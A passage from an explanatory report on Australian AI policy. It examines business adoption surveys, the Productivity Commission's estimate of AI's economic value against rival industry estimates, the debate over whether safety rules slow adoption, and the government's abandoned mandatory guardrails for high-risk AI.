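The Centre's *AI adoption insights* (Leaver, 2026) reports that 43% of these businesses were adopting AI between December 2025 and February 2026, down from 45% in the previous quarter. It describes adoption as "recovering" because the monthly figure reached 44% in February after a dip in January, but a sample of 400 is too small to show a recovery. Even with perfect random sampling, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The two-point fall between the quarters could also easily be due to chance.

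It is also unclear which answers count as adopting. MLex's *AI adoption by SMEs reveals 'positive trend,' Australian government says* (2025) reports that in the last quarter of 2024, 40% of businesses were adopting AI, 38% had no plans to adopt it and 21% were not aware of how to use it. These figures add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for businesses that meant to start within a year, so the 40% probably includes them.

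The official figures are far lower. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Characteristics of Australian Business* (2026), 12% of businesses used AI in 2024–25, up from 1% in 2021–22. The bureau's release on the same survey, *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25*, gives shares of 35% for large businesses, 22% for medium-sized ones and about 11% for small and micro businesses.

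Timing explains little of the difference. The bureau's figures cover the year to June 2025, but the tracker was already at 40% in late 2024. Company size does not explain it either, because the tracker covers small and medium-sized businesses, which the bureau found use AI less than large companies do.

The questions probably matter more. The bureau asked businesses which technologies they used from a list that included AI. The Centre asks only about AI, defines it broadly as technology that simulates intelligent behaviour, and probably counts plans to use it as well as actual use. A café owner who occasionally asks ChatGPT to describe a dish might say yes to the Centre but not think to tick AI on the bureau's list.

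The samples also differ. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Characteristics of Australian Business methodology* (2026) describes a random sample of about 7,000 employing businesses, of which 87.9% responded. The tracker uses research panels, whose members may be more comfortable with digital tools than the average business owner. The bureau also excludes education and training, while health and education are among the leading sectors in the tracker.

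A third survey, NAB's *Embracing AI* (2026), produced results closer to the Centre's. It found that about 40% of small and medium-sized businesses were actively using AI in early 2026 and a further 13% planned to. If that is right, counting plans as adoption cannot fully explain the gap between the Centre's figure and the bureau's. The bureau's 12% is still the firmer estimate of how many businesses regard AI as one of the technologies they use, because its sample is much better. The bureau will ask more about AI in its 2026–27 survey.

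The tracker is more useful for the reasons businesses give for not adopting AI. About 65% of non-adopters said they distrusted AI's decisions or wanted to keep human control, and 54% saw no relevance to their business. Guidance on safeguards might persuade some of the first group, but it would do little for a builder who sees no use for AI. Fewer than 30% of construction businesses are adopting it.

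### What firms say and what they have in place

The tracker also asks about safeguards, but each option begins "We/We will" or "We are/We will be", so a business can tick a safeguard it only plans to introduce. Even so, only about half of current AI users said they check AI results before the results affect customers. According to Leaver, far fewer are open with customers about their use of AI or have a complaints process.

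The Responsible AI Index, which the Centre sponsors, measures safeguards in more detail. For the 2025 edition, *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), Fifth Quadrant surveyed 418 people responsible for AI in their organisations. It scored their answers on 45 practices in areas such as fairness and accountability, according to HRD's *Rise in firms 'leading' in AI adoption, says new report*. It placed 12% of organisations in the top category, up four percentage points in a year. Only 23% had fully implemented human oversight, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* (2025).

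The best-known result is that 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, while only 29% had put the matching practices in place. In its October 2025 guidance, the Centre attributes both figures to the 2025 Index. But Western Independent's *AI accountability in business* (2024) reported the same figures for the 2024 Index, which scored 38 practices instead of 45. The Centre may have carried the old figures forward, although two different surveys could produce identical results. The gap is well supported for 2024, when organisations had adopted an average of 12 of the 38 practices, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024).

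The Index relies on what organisations report about themselves, so the real gap could be wider. The 2025 edition also found that confidence in responsible AI had fallen among organisations with 20 to 99 employees, a group that includes the freight company. The Centre concludes that smaller organisations struggle with the more demanding practices.

### What the buyer of a model cannot check

Even if the freight company followed every practice, it would still depend on what its supplier tells it. The company can see which applicants the tool recommends, but it cannot inspect the data the developer used to train the model or change how the model weighs a gap in someone's work history. The supplier may have little more access or control if it built the tool on another company's general-purpose model.

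The National AI Centre recognises that a single organisation in the supply chain may not know or control everything that affects risk. It asks developers to share as much as they can with the organisations that use their systems, while protecting commercially sensitive information. A reluctant developer could withhold a good deal under that exception. A company with 30 staff has little power to bargain with a developer that refuses to share its test results. The company can go without the tool or buy another one, which may run on the same model.

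An update can also change the tool after the company has tested it. With careful monitoring, the company might notice that the shortlists had changed, but by then the tool could have rejected good applicants, and the company might have no way to restore the old version.

The freight company has even less control over a general-purpose model's most dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone write malware. The Centre accepts that nobody can test every possible use of such a model before release, and that even the developers don't fully understand these systems. The Centre leaves testing for cyberattack and weapons risks to developers, and its advice is voluntary for them, as it is for the freight company.

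## What adoption is worth, and whether safety rules slow it

The federal government promotes AI adoption mainly because it expects adoption to raise productivity, which determines how fast wages and living standards can grow over the long run. Australia's productivity grew more slowly in the decade to 2020 than in any other decade in 60 years. In December 2024 the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked for reforms that could speed up productivity growth, and one of the five inquiries that followed dealt with AI. Its final report, the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), estimates that AI will likely add about $116 billion to the economy.

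The Commission also warns that badly designed rules could shrink that gain by putting businesses off AI. But some researchers and campaigners argue that distrust is holding adoption back and that credible safety rules would speed it up.

### How the Commission reached $116 billion

The Commission estimated how much AI will raise multifactor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. To do this, it multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI will affect by the average gain in that work. It started from a low estimate by the American economist Daron Acemoglu and changed two of his assumptions.

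| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | 70% |
| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in that activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain for the whole economy over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Acemoglu took his 23% from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images), which used 2022 computing prices and assumed each firm would build its own system. The Productivity Commission pointed out that computing costs have been falling by about 22% a year, which would make half of such tasks worth automating within a decade. Many firms will also rent a ready-made system instead of building one. The computer vision study found 88% of the tasks would be profitable to automate if a single system could serve the whole United States, and the Commission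 rounded this to 90%. It then assumed an even split between custom and ready-made systems and averaged the 50% and 90% figures to get 70%.

The Commission's other change was to treat half of all AI uses as saving capital as well as labour, whereas Acemoglu counted only labour. It reasoned that if eight programmers can do the work of ten, their employer also needs fewer laptops and less office space. Both estimates assume that AI cuts the labour in affected tasks by 21.5% on average, with larger savings on easy tasks than on hard ones.

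The Commission converted the productivity gain into dollars by first dividing the 2.3% by labour's share of national income, 53%, which gave a 4.3% rise in output per worker. This step assumes that businesses invest more when productivity rises, and it accounts for almost half of the final sum. The economy was worth $2.67 trillion in 2023–24, and 4.3% of that is about $116 billion, or $4,400 per person.

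The arithmetic shows that the Commission's $116 billion of extra GDP "over the next decade" is one year's extra output once the full gain is reached, in an economy the size of Australia's in 2023–24. If the gain built up evenly, the ten-year total would be roughly $600 billion.

The seven studies that the Commission reviewed cover the United States, the European Union and Canada, but not Australia. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.53% is the lowest, and other estimates built up from individual tasks go as high as 6.8%. The top of the Commission's range, 13%, comes from comparing AI with earlier technological revolutions, not from studying what AI does at work. At the bottom of the range, the gain would be about $26 billion.

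The Productivity Commission considers 2.3% conservative, and its media release on the interim report said that AI would "likely" add more than $116 billion. "Likely" is a confident word for an estimate that depends so heavily on one assumption, the share of tasks where AI is profitable. Raising that share from 23% to 70% triples Acemoglu's result, while counting savings in capital adds only about 40%. The Commission also treats the 70%, which is a forecast of what will be profitable, as a forecast of what businesses will do. A business may know that a tool would pay for itself and still not get round to buying it. In this model, each percentage point by which actual use falls short of 70% reduces the gain by about $1.7 billion a year.

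The estimate could also be too low. Most of the experiments behind the 21.5% tested older models, and the Productivity Commission notes that the gains are growing as AI improves. If AI speeds up scientific discovery, the long-run gain could be much larger. Some benefits, such as free or better products, may never be fully counted in GDP. But workers displaced by AI may move to less productive jobs, and weak competition or slow uptake could reduce the gain. The Commission stresses the "considerable uncertainty" about the size of the effect.

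The $116 billion estimate does not deduct the harm AI causes, such as losses from AI-assisted fraud. It also measures the value of AI rather than the effect of AI reforms, which the Commission says it could not directly estimate. The figure therefore does not show how much Australia would lose by regulating AI or gain by leaving it alone.

### Why other estimates reach $600 billion

A nearly identical figure, $115 billion a year by 2030, comes from a different source, a report by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry association. The report covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Microsoft's *Generative AI could contribute $115 billion annually to Australia’s economy by 2030* presents the figure as a maximum that depends on how quickly industries adopt the technology. The low end of the report's range is $45 billion, according to Startup Daily. iTnews'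 *Research predicts AI to create 200,000 jobs in Australia by 2030* reports that about 70% of the $115 billion would come from higher productivity.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has also claimed that AI could be worth $115 billion a year to Australia by 2030. An article published by the University of Sydney (2025) urged caution because the company has a commercial interest in Australian regulation. It noted that OpenAI had hired Kate Pounder, who ran the Tech Council when the council and Microsoft published their report. Information Age, whose publisher sat on the steering committee of a later OpenAI-funded study, reported that the study raised the figure to $142 billion. Of that, $112 billion would come from adoption and most of the rest from building an Australian AI industry.

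The government uses the largest figure. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said on its page about the National AI Plan that AI and automation could generate up to $600 billion a year by 2030. That is the top of a range from the consultancy McKinsey, which began at $170 billion, according to InnovationAus. "Automation" can include machinery and software without AI. Three other estimates fall between the extremes or close to the Commission's. They come from Google's *AI to drive $280 billion in growth for Australia*, a report by the economist John Mangan that the University of Adelaide's *Greater AI utilisation could add $200 billion a year* (2024) summarises, and modelling that the consultancy EY (2026) released in August.

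| Producer | Extra output a year | When | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity Commission | About $116 billion | After ten years | AI, including the investment it attracts |
| EY | $95 billion to $116 billion | 2036 | Greater adoption of AI |
| Microsoft and the Tech Council | $45 billion to $115 billion | 2030 | Generative AI only |
| Study funded by OpenAI | Up to $142 billion | 2030 | Adoption, an Australian AI industry and exports |
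| John Mangan | More than $200 billion | 2023–2030 | Greater use of AI in key industries |
| Google | $280 billion | 2030 | Generative AI and older kinds |
| McKinsey | $170 billion to $600 billion | 2030 | AI and automation |

The estimates for 2030 range from $45 billion to $600 billion, but they measure different things. The lowest covers one kind of AI, adopted slowly, and the highest adds other forms of automation, adopted fast. The forecasts also differ in how soon the benefits arrive. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI sell AI, and the studies they produced or paid for put the gains by 2030 at or above what the Commission expects after ten years. The companies' commercial interest doesn't prove the studies wrong, but it is a reason to prefer the Commission's estimate, in which readers can check and change every step.

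The top of EY's range matches the Commission's $116 billion partly by coincidence. EY assumes a similar productivity gain, of 2.0% to 2.4%, but expects a considerably smaller gain as a share of GDP. It puts the lower end of its range at 2.6% of GDP, which implies an economy of about $3.7 trillion in 2036, while the Commission's $116 billion is 4.3% of a much smaller economy.

### The Commission's case for using existing law first

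In its August 2025 interim report, the Productivity Commission recommended that the government pause the proposed mandatory guardrails until agencies had reviewed existing laws. More than 700 submissions followed. By the time the Commission sent its final report to Treasurer Jim Chalmers on 10 December, the National AI Plan had set the guardrails aside. In the final report, the Commission welcomed that decision and said economy-wide regulation, such as the guardrails and the European Union's AI Act, should be a last resort.

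The Commission wants agencies to ask first how people use AI in their field, then how much harm it adds compared with what would happen without it, and then whether current law covers that harm. If the law does not, they should try clearer guidance, better enforcement or an amendment, and then a new law that applies to any technology. In its view, Parliament should write a law about AI itself only if none of these is feasible or adequate.

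The Productivity Commission's model is the 2024 federal law on deepfake sexual images. AI had made such images easy to produce, and Parliament responded by making it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or were created or altered with AI or other technology. The Commission accepts that this approach has limits. Australia regulates the design of cars directly, for example, because general laws would not do enough to prevent injuries from defective vehicles.

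A technology-neutral law leaves fewer loopholes. An employer who rejects applicants because of their age does the same wrong with a spreadsheet as with an AI hiring tool, but a law aimed only at AI would punish the employer only in the second case. Such a law might also lead the employer to keep using the spreadsheet, even if the AI tool were fairer.

The Commission had three objections to the guardrails themselves. The first was that they did not account for how existing law dealt with high-risk uses. The second was that they might have treated common tools such as ChatGPT as high-risk by default, because the proposal covered general-purpose models above a technical threshold that the government had not specified. The third was that they regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping, that do not directly prevent harm and that some industries already have to follow. Makers of medical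 devices, for instance, would have had to meet similar requirements twice.

Business groups mostly supported delay, while unions, child-safety groups and others wanted dedicated legislation because AI was developing so fast. The Human Technology Institute proposed a quick review of existing law alongside work on the guardrails as a compromise. The research centre ADM+S argued that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that existing laws are extremely hard to apply without an overarching AI law. For example, an applicant rejected by the freight company's hiring tool has a right not to be discriminated against, but she may need a developer's records to prove that she was. A duty to keep those records is the kind of process rule that the Commission doubts.

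The Commission replies that such gaps differ from one law to another and that agencies should find them before Parliament fills them. This order is reasonable if the agencies work quickly. The final report says that the reviews are urgent and that any not yet under way should start immediately, but it sets no deadline for finishing them. It names only three completed reviews, by the health department, the medical devices regulator and Treasury.

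### The evidence that rules reduce investment

The Commission's strongest evidence comes from Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Studies that the Productivity Commission cites found that after the law took effect:

- European firms cut the data they stored by 26% relative to American firms.
- Venture investment in European technology fell by 24% relative to the United States.
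- The profits of data-intensive European firms fell by 1.9 percentage points.
- Half as many new apps entered the global market.

Large firms that were active in privacy also spent an average of more than US$3 million preparing for the law, and smaller firms' costs were proportionally higher. Another study found that companies shifted from radical inventions towards smaller improvements, which contribute less to productivity.

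The Commission admits that most of these studies measured short-term effects, which may have faded as firms adapted. But it notes that many American firms also had to follow the European law, so comparisons with the United States may understate some of the damage.

The findings are more useful as a warning about broad rules than as a forecast of what AI safety rules would do. The privacy law covers any firm, large or small, that handles Europeans' personal data. The guardrails would have been narrower, and a law for frontier developers would cover even fewer companies. Some of the effects were also part of the privacy law's purpose, since a firm that stores less personal data has less to leak. The fall in new apps is harder to defend, unless people were better off without most of the missing apps.

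The Australian evidence is mainly what companies told the inquiry. The Australian Information Industry Association said a "wait-and-see" effect was dampening investment. The accounting software company MYOB wanted to know when the guardrails would arrive, which uses they would cover and who in the supply chain would be liable. Montu, a health care company, reported hesitancy to adopt AI because liability was unclear. It feared excessive regulation but also told the Commission that an absence of clear rules "creates risks of its own".

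These companies complained largely about not knowing what the law would be. The government answered MYOB's questions by dropping the guardrails, but it could also have answered them by enacting clear ones. The Commission argues that new laws would create uncertainty too, because courts have to test them and they may overlap with older laws. That is probably true for the first few years, but waiting also leaves companies guessing. They have had to guess since July 2026, when the government promised AI Standards that do not yet exist in law.

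The companies' statements do not show how much investment Australia lost, if any. In its interim report, the Productivity Commission wrote that this was "difficult to know". The final report drops that phrase and finds that Australian businesses compare relatively poorly with those overseas in adopting and investing in AI. The Commission remains unsure how much of this is due to policy.

International comparisons conflict on whether Australia lags in using AI. Australia ranked in the top ten countries for visits to ChatGPT per person in March 2024, and 49% of Australians in an Ipsos survey for Google had used AI in the past year, against an average of 48% across 21 countries. In a Deloitte survey of workers and students, though, Australians used AI less than the average for Asia and the Pacific. Domestic figures conflict too. The Commission quotes a CSIRO estimate that 68% of Australian businesses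 had adopted AI by March 2023, far higher than any figure the Centre or the Bureau of Statistics has found since. If Australian businesses do lag, existing AI rules cannot be the cause, because Australia had no general AI law. Fear of future rules might be a cause, as might the low level of Australian business investment in general, which the Commission offers as a partial explanation.

### The argument that distrust holds adoption back

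The opposite view draws first on polling. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, found that half of Australians used AI regularly and 65% expected benefits from its use in society. HRD's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use* reports that only 36% were willing to trust it and 78% were concerned about negative outcomes. The Melbourne researchers designed and ran the survey independently, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Australia Lags in Trust of AI Despite Growing Use*. KPMG concluded that government and industry could build trust by extending the Voluntary AI Safety Standard and keeping Australia's safeguards in line with international law.

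Other polls also found concern about AI. Roy Morgan (2025) surveyed 1,413 adults by text message in early October 2025, and 61 per cent said that, for them personally, AI created more problems than it solved. One in four thought AI posed a risk of human extinction within two decades.

Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, goes furthest, arguing that adoption will rise when AI "becomes genuinely trustworthy", not because of campaigns about its benefits (Noetel, 2026). His team surveyed 933 Australians for its 2025 study of attitudes to AI risk, and 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). In his article on the results, he writes that nine in ten Australians said the safeguards he discusses would increase their trust. If he is right, the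 government's courses and advice centres will do less to raise adoption than a regulator would.

The Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation that campaigns for safe AI, has asked people more directly about rules. It reports that, in an earlier survey, people said clear rules against widely agreed harms, stronger privacy protection and openness about AI's role in decisions would raise their trust. In its *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), the most popular option was still a balance between safety and innovation. When the survey removed that option and left a choice between strict and minimal rules, 69% chose strict ones, including people who would have preferred something in between.

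These surveys are good evidence that Australians want AI to be safer, but much weaker evidence that safety rules would lead to more use. Someone asked whether a new safeguard would raise her trust has little reason to say no. Her answer doesn't show how much her trust would rise, whether it would last or whether she would do anything differently.

### Australians use AI that they do not trust

The Melbourne study found that 50% of Australians use AI regularly but only 36% are willing to trust it. At least 14% of Australians therefore use AI regularly despite being unwilling to trust it. They make up more than a quarter of regular users, and the true share is higher if some people who trust AI do not use it regularly.

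A Stanford University index cited by the Productivity Commission lists Australians among the least optimistic people about AI, together with Germans, Britons and Americans. Yet the United States attracts far more AI investment than any other country, which shows that a country can lead in AI while its people have doubts about it. This does not show that trust is irrelevant, because many things besides public opinion determine where investors put their money.

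Few Australians have noticed the safeguards the government has announced. In the Minderoo Foundation's February 2026 survey, only 9% of Australians had heard of the AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan. After reading a short description, most respondents thought the two could be effective, so better publicity might help. But the Institute can't have changed many people's willingness to use AI in the first months after the government announced it.

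Trust could still matter for the most valuable uses. A person may ask a chatbot for a recipe without trusting it, yet refuse to let it assess her loan application or read her medical scan. A count of regular users would not show this refusal. Businesses may likewise try AI on emails but not on decisions that affect customers. The Centre's own survey partly supports this, because most businesses that had not adopted AI cited distrust of its decisions or a wish to keep human control. That answer combines two motives, though, and a business that wants a person in charge might keep one there however well the government regulated AI.

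The two sides partly agree. The Productivity Commission accepts that "consistent and reliable regulation" can promote trust and make businesses more willing to adopt AI, but it objects to broad rules that duplicate existing law. In its model, a rule that raised profitable use by one percentage point would be worth about $1.7 billion a year, and a rule that lowered it by one point would cost the same amount. To tell whether a particular rule raised or lowered use, researchers would need evidence from the industry it covered, from before and after it took effect. The European privacy studies and the trust surveys don't provide that evidence for AI safety rules in Australia.

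### Other obstacles, and the gains so far

The law is only one of the things that might stop a business from using AI. According to Startup Daily, the report by Microsoft and the Tech Council listed technological capability, readiness within the business, awareness and skills, and the responsible use of AI as barriers. NAB's low score for workforce readiness in small and medium-sized businesses also suggests that there are barriers other than the law.

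Software prices are unlikely to be the main obstacle to adoption, at least for simple tools. The Productivity Commission put a premium chatbot subscription at about $40 a month and calculated that a 1% rise in an average worker's productivity is worth $150 a month. A subscription would therefore pay for itself if it made the worker about a quarter of one per cent more productive. Training staff, organising data and checking the results cost more, and these costs are harder to predict.

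Large businesses use AI about three times as often as small ones. This may suggest that legal risk is not the main barrier, since large companies attract more attention from regulators and are more worth suing. However, they also have lawyers who can tell them what the law requires, so unclear law may deter the smallest businesses most. EY notes that businesses that introduced other improvements during the year were more likely to use AI. This suggests that adoption depends partly on whether a business is able and inclined to change, which adding or removing a safety rule would do little to affect.

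Some businesses already report benefits from AI. The Commonwealth Bank attributed a 30% fall in fraud reported by its customers to measures such as AI-powered alerts about transactions. Telstra, the telecommunications company, said that an AI tool had cut follow-up calls from customers with service problems by 20%. The Productivity Commission took both figures from the companies. The bank's figure covers several measures, so AI's share of the improvement is unclear.

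Evidence for whole economies is thinner. According to Information Age, the OpenAI-funded study claims that AI already adds $21 billion a year to Australia's GDP, or a little under 1% of the economy. The Commission cites a 2024 American survey suggesting that AI was saving workers 1.4% of their hours. Saved hours raise output only if people use them to produce something else. An accountant who finishes a report an hour early might take on another client, check the report more carefully or go home. She is better off in each case, but only the extra client is certain to appear in the productivity figures.

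## The mandatory guardrails proposal and its abandonment

The federal government proposed the mandatory guardrails in September 2024, arguing that existing law could not deal with AI's distinct risks. Fifteen months later it set the guardrails aside and based its policy on existing law.

### From a discussion paper to draft duties

According to Digital Policy Alert, the industry department began consulting on 1 June 2023 with a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. The Australian Government counted more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals, and published an interim response on 17 January 2024. The law firm Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* concludes from it that existing laws did not adequately address AI's risks and that the government meant to regulate instead of relying only on companies' promises. Ministers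 had not yet decided whether to amend existing laws or write a new one. At least ten sets of laws might have needed changes, according to Hawker Britton's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*.

The government then appointed the temporary AI Expert Group to advise on the guardrails. Its members included Bill Simpson-Young of the Gradient Institute, which later helped write the Centre's adoption guidance, and the professors Kimberlee Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson, who all belong to ADM+S. ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024) credits the group with leading the work on the guardrails, while the Australian Government says only that it consulted the group when developing them.

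The result was the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a proposals paper with the same title as the discussion paper. The department called the current regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for AI's distinct risks because many laws place duties on the organisation that uses an AI system but not on the company that built it, and mostly apply after someone has been harmed. A harmed person may be unable to prove her case because she can't find out how the system reached its decision. Some industries, such as medical devices, had to meet safety requirements before selling a product, but many did not.

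The public had four weeks to respond. By 17 October the government had published 275 submissions (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, *Taking responsibility*, 2024). The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) called the paper "thoughtfully prepared". *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), by the academics Angus, Bailo and colleagues, agreed with the government that the existing system was not fit for purpose.

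### Which uses counted as high-risk

The department proposed principles instead of a fixed list of high-risk uses. An organisation would have had to consider whether its use of AI could harm:

- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position or reputation, or something of similar importance to them
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
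- the Australian economy, society, environment or rule of law

It would then have had to judge how severe and widespread the harm could be, including how likely it was and how well any safeguards worked.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave examples to show which uses of AI would be high-risk. Software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be. A rostering system could be too, for instance if it ignored employees' caring duties. Software that fills in payroll forms from existing attendance records probably would not be. Unlocking a phone with one's face would not necessarily be high-risk. Whether a shop's use of facial recognition was high-risk would depend on what the shop did with the results.

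The European Union and Canada preferred lists of high-risk uses. A list is easier to follow, but it can catch harmless uses and miss new ones. Principles can cover uses nobody has thought of yet, but they would have left each organisation to classify its own system. An organisation that wanted to avoid the duties would have had a reason to play down the risk. In its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, the Reserve Bank of Australia, the country's central bank, asked for more clarity about the definitions.

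In its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High Risk AI Settings* (2024), the Australian Information Industry Association suggested a "whitelist" to fully exempt uses that serve the public good, such as cyber defence. Extra paperwork could slow down a security team, but a blanket exemption would also cover a defensive tool that could mistakenly shut down a hospital's network.

### General-purpose models

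The principles work best when an organisation knows what it will use a system for. The developer of a general-purpose model often can't know this, because its customers might use the same model to write advertisements, sort patients or look for flaws in software. The department argued that by the time a danger became foreseeable, it might be too late to prevent, so it proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models, whatever their use.

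It defined such a model as one that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes. The definition set no minimum size or ability, so it could have covered even a small model that runs on a laptop. The department also asked whether it should instead use a technical threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 calculations during training. The choice between these figures would have greatly affected how many models the law covered. The Productivity Commission was probably referring to this open question when it later criticised an unspecified threshold.

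### The duty missing from the voluntary list

The tenth guardrail on the mandatory list was a conformity assessment, a formal check on the other nine, rather than the stakeholder consultation in the voluntary standard.

The developer would have needed this assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market, and periodically after that. It would also have needed a new one after retraining the system or changing it in a way that significantly affected compliance. An organisation that passed would have received a certificate to show the public.

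The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had not decided whether developers, outside assessors or a government body would check compliance, and it recognised that there might not be enough qualified assessors at first. A developer that certified its own model would have had to keep better records, but nobody else would necessarily have tested whether its claims were true.

### What a developer and a hospital would have had to do

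Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model and a hospital uses it to read referrals and suggest which patients doctors should see first. A mistake could delay urgent treatment, so the use would almost certainly have counted as high-risk. The department's proposal would have divided the main duties as follows.

| Subject | Developer of the model | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Manage flaws in the model, such as bias or weak security, and foreseeable risks | Follow the developer's instructions and manage the risks of using the model on patients |
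| Data | Check, trace and protect the training data | Check and protect any data it adds |
| Testing | Test performance and try to provoke dangerous behaviour | Monitor the system for new risks |
| Human control | Design the system so that staff can understand it and step in | Train the staff who oversee it |
| Information | Explain the model's abilities, limits and risks to the hospital | Tell patients that AI informs decisions about them; report failures to the developer |
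| Complaints | No separate duty | Give patients a way to challenge the outcome |
| Records | Document design, data and tests; tell the government about training runs for the most advanced, potentially dangerous models | Keep records of how it uses the system |
| Conformity assessment | Complete one before release | Complete a new one if it retrains the system or changes it significantly |

The department cited a device that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, which led doctors to undertreat them. If the hospital's system relied on such readings, it might rank those patients too low. The hospital would have had to watch for the problem and report it. The developer would have had to tell the hospital about the model's known limits but could still have protected trade secrets, much as it can under the voluntary guidance.

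The hospital might also have become a developer by training the model further on its own patient records, because the draft definition included anyone who adapts a model. The department asked for advice on how much a deployer should be able to change before taking on a developer's duties. For a hospital without AI engineers, the answer could have determined whether adapting the model was worthwhile.

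### Three legal routes

The department set out three ways to make the guardrails binding. One was to amend existing laws field by field. The medical devices regulator, for instance, could have added the missing guardrails to its own rules. Businesses and regulators already knew these laws, and regulators could have learned from each other. However, a regulator could impose duties only on the companies its law already covered, and some regulators might have lacked the staff or interest to do the work.

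Another option was a framework law, which would have defined high-risk use and the guardrails once for the whole economy. Those definitions would have had no force until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would then have enforced the guardrails with their existing penalties. The wording would have been consistent, but gaps would have remained wherever no existing law applied to the developer.

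The third route was an AI Act with its own duties and an independent regulator, which could have been a new body or an existing one with more powers. The department modelled it on a bill then before Canada's Parliament. The Act would not have applied where another law already met the same standard, so a hospital might have dealt with the medical devices regulator for an AI diagnostic device and the AI regulator for other high-risk systems. The Act risked duplicating existing rules and causing disputes over which regulator was responsible, and setting up the AI regulator would have taken time and money.

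The Department of Industry, Science and Resources did not formally choose a route, but its analysis favoured an AI Act on coverage, since only an Act would have reached developers across the economy and made enforcement consistent. The department also expected that amending laws one at a time could take longer than a single reform and would raise costs for organisations that work in several sectors.

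### The Senate committee splits

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence chose the AI Act. Its final report of November 2024 made 13 recommendations:

- **High-risk AI (1 to 3).** Pass an economy-wide law, define high-risk uses by principles and an open-ended list, and put general-purpose models on the list.
- **Industry and infrastructure (4 and 13).** Give more support to Australian AI capability, and coordinate the growth of AI infrastructure.
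- **Work (5 to 7).** Treat AI that affects people's rights at work as high-risk, apply health and safety law to AI at work, and consult workers and employers on further rules.
- **Creative work (8 to 10).** Keep consulting creators, make developers disclose and pay for the copyrighted works they train on, and find a way to pay creators for commercial AI output based on their work.
- **Automated decisions (11 and 12).** Give people a right to meaningful information about automated decisions that significantly affect them, and carry out the reforms recommended by the royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients.

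The Coalition's members, McGrath and Reynolds, disagreed with the central recommendation in their *Dissenting report*. They would accept an AI Act only as a "last resort", to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not, and argued that it would inevitably reduce private-sector productivity. They opposed treating all AI that affects rights at work as high-risk, and thought a list of high-risk uses would be redundant if the principles were good enough. They supported several other recommendations, including those on fair payment for creators and on infrastructure.

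The same senators called the government's "complete inaction" on AI a disgrace because it had admitted in January that existing laws were inadequate. Wanting quick action is consistent with preferring to amend existing laws rather than pass a new Act, but the senators did not say which amendments should come first. Their position on a new Act was close to the one the Labor government adopted a year later.

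Senator David Pocock supported all 13 recommendations but wanted the government to move faster. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, Pocock (2024) asked for guardrails legislation in the next sitting period and money for a national AI safety centre in the next budget. He quoted Greg Sadler, chief executive of the Good Ancestors Project, who told the committee that the National AI Centre's focus on adoption gave it a "competing requirement with safety". Sadler wanted a separate institute, on the British model, to study the risks of frontier AI. The government announced an institute a year later but did not announce the legislation.

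### How the government changed course

When Ed Husic launched the guardrails, he presented them as something businesses wanted, saying that business had "called for greater clarity around using AI safely", according to AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). Many business groups wanted a different approach. McGrath and Reynolds cite three that gave evidence to the Senate inquiry. The Financial Services Council warned against red tape where an industry already had its own rules, the Governance Institute of Australia recommended reviewing existing laws, and the Digital Industry Group wanted the government to clarify and strengthen those laws before passing new ones. These groups objected mainly to duplication and to passing new laws before reviewing or clarifying existing ones, and none of them, in the evidence the senators cite,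 argued that AI needed no rules.

Tim Ayres replaced Husic as industry minister in May 2025. Husic had not brought a bill to Parliament in the eight months since the proposals paper came out, so Ayres could drop the guardrails without repealing anything. In August the Productivity Commission recommended pausing work on them, which gave the government an economic argument from its own adviser. The timing fits with the new minister and business opposition both having mattered, but it does not show how much either contributed. Slow progress under Husic suggests that the proposal may have been in trouble before he left.

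The government announced its decision in the Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025) on 2 December. The Plan has three goals, each with three areas of action:

- **Capture the opportunity:** build digital infrastructure such as data centres, support Australian AI capability and attract investment.
- **Spread the benefits:** increase adoption, train and support workers, and improve public services.
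- **Keep Australians safe:** reduce harms, promote responsible practices and work with other countries on shared norms.

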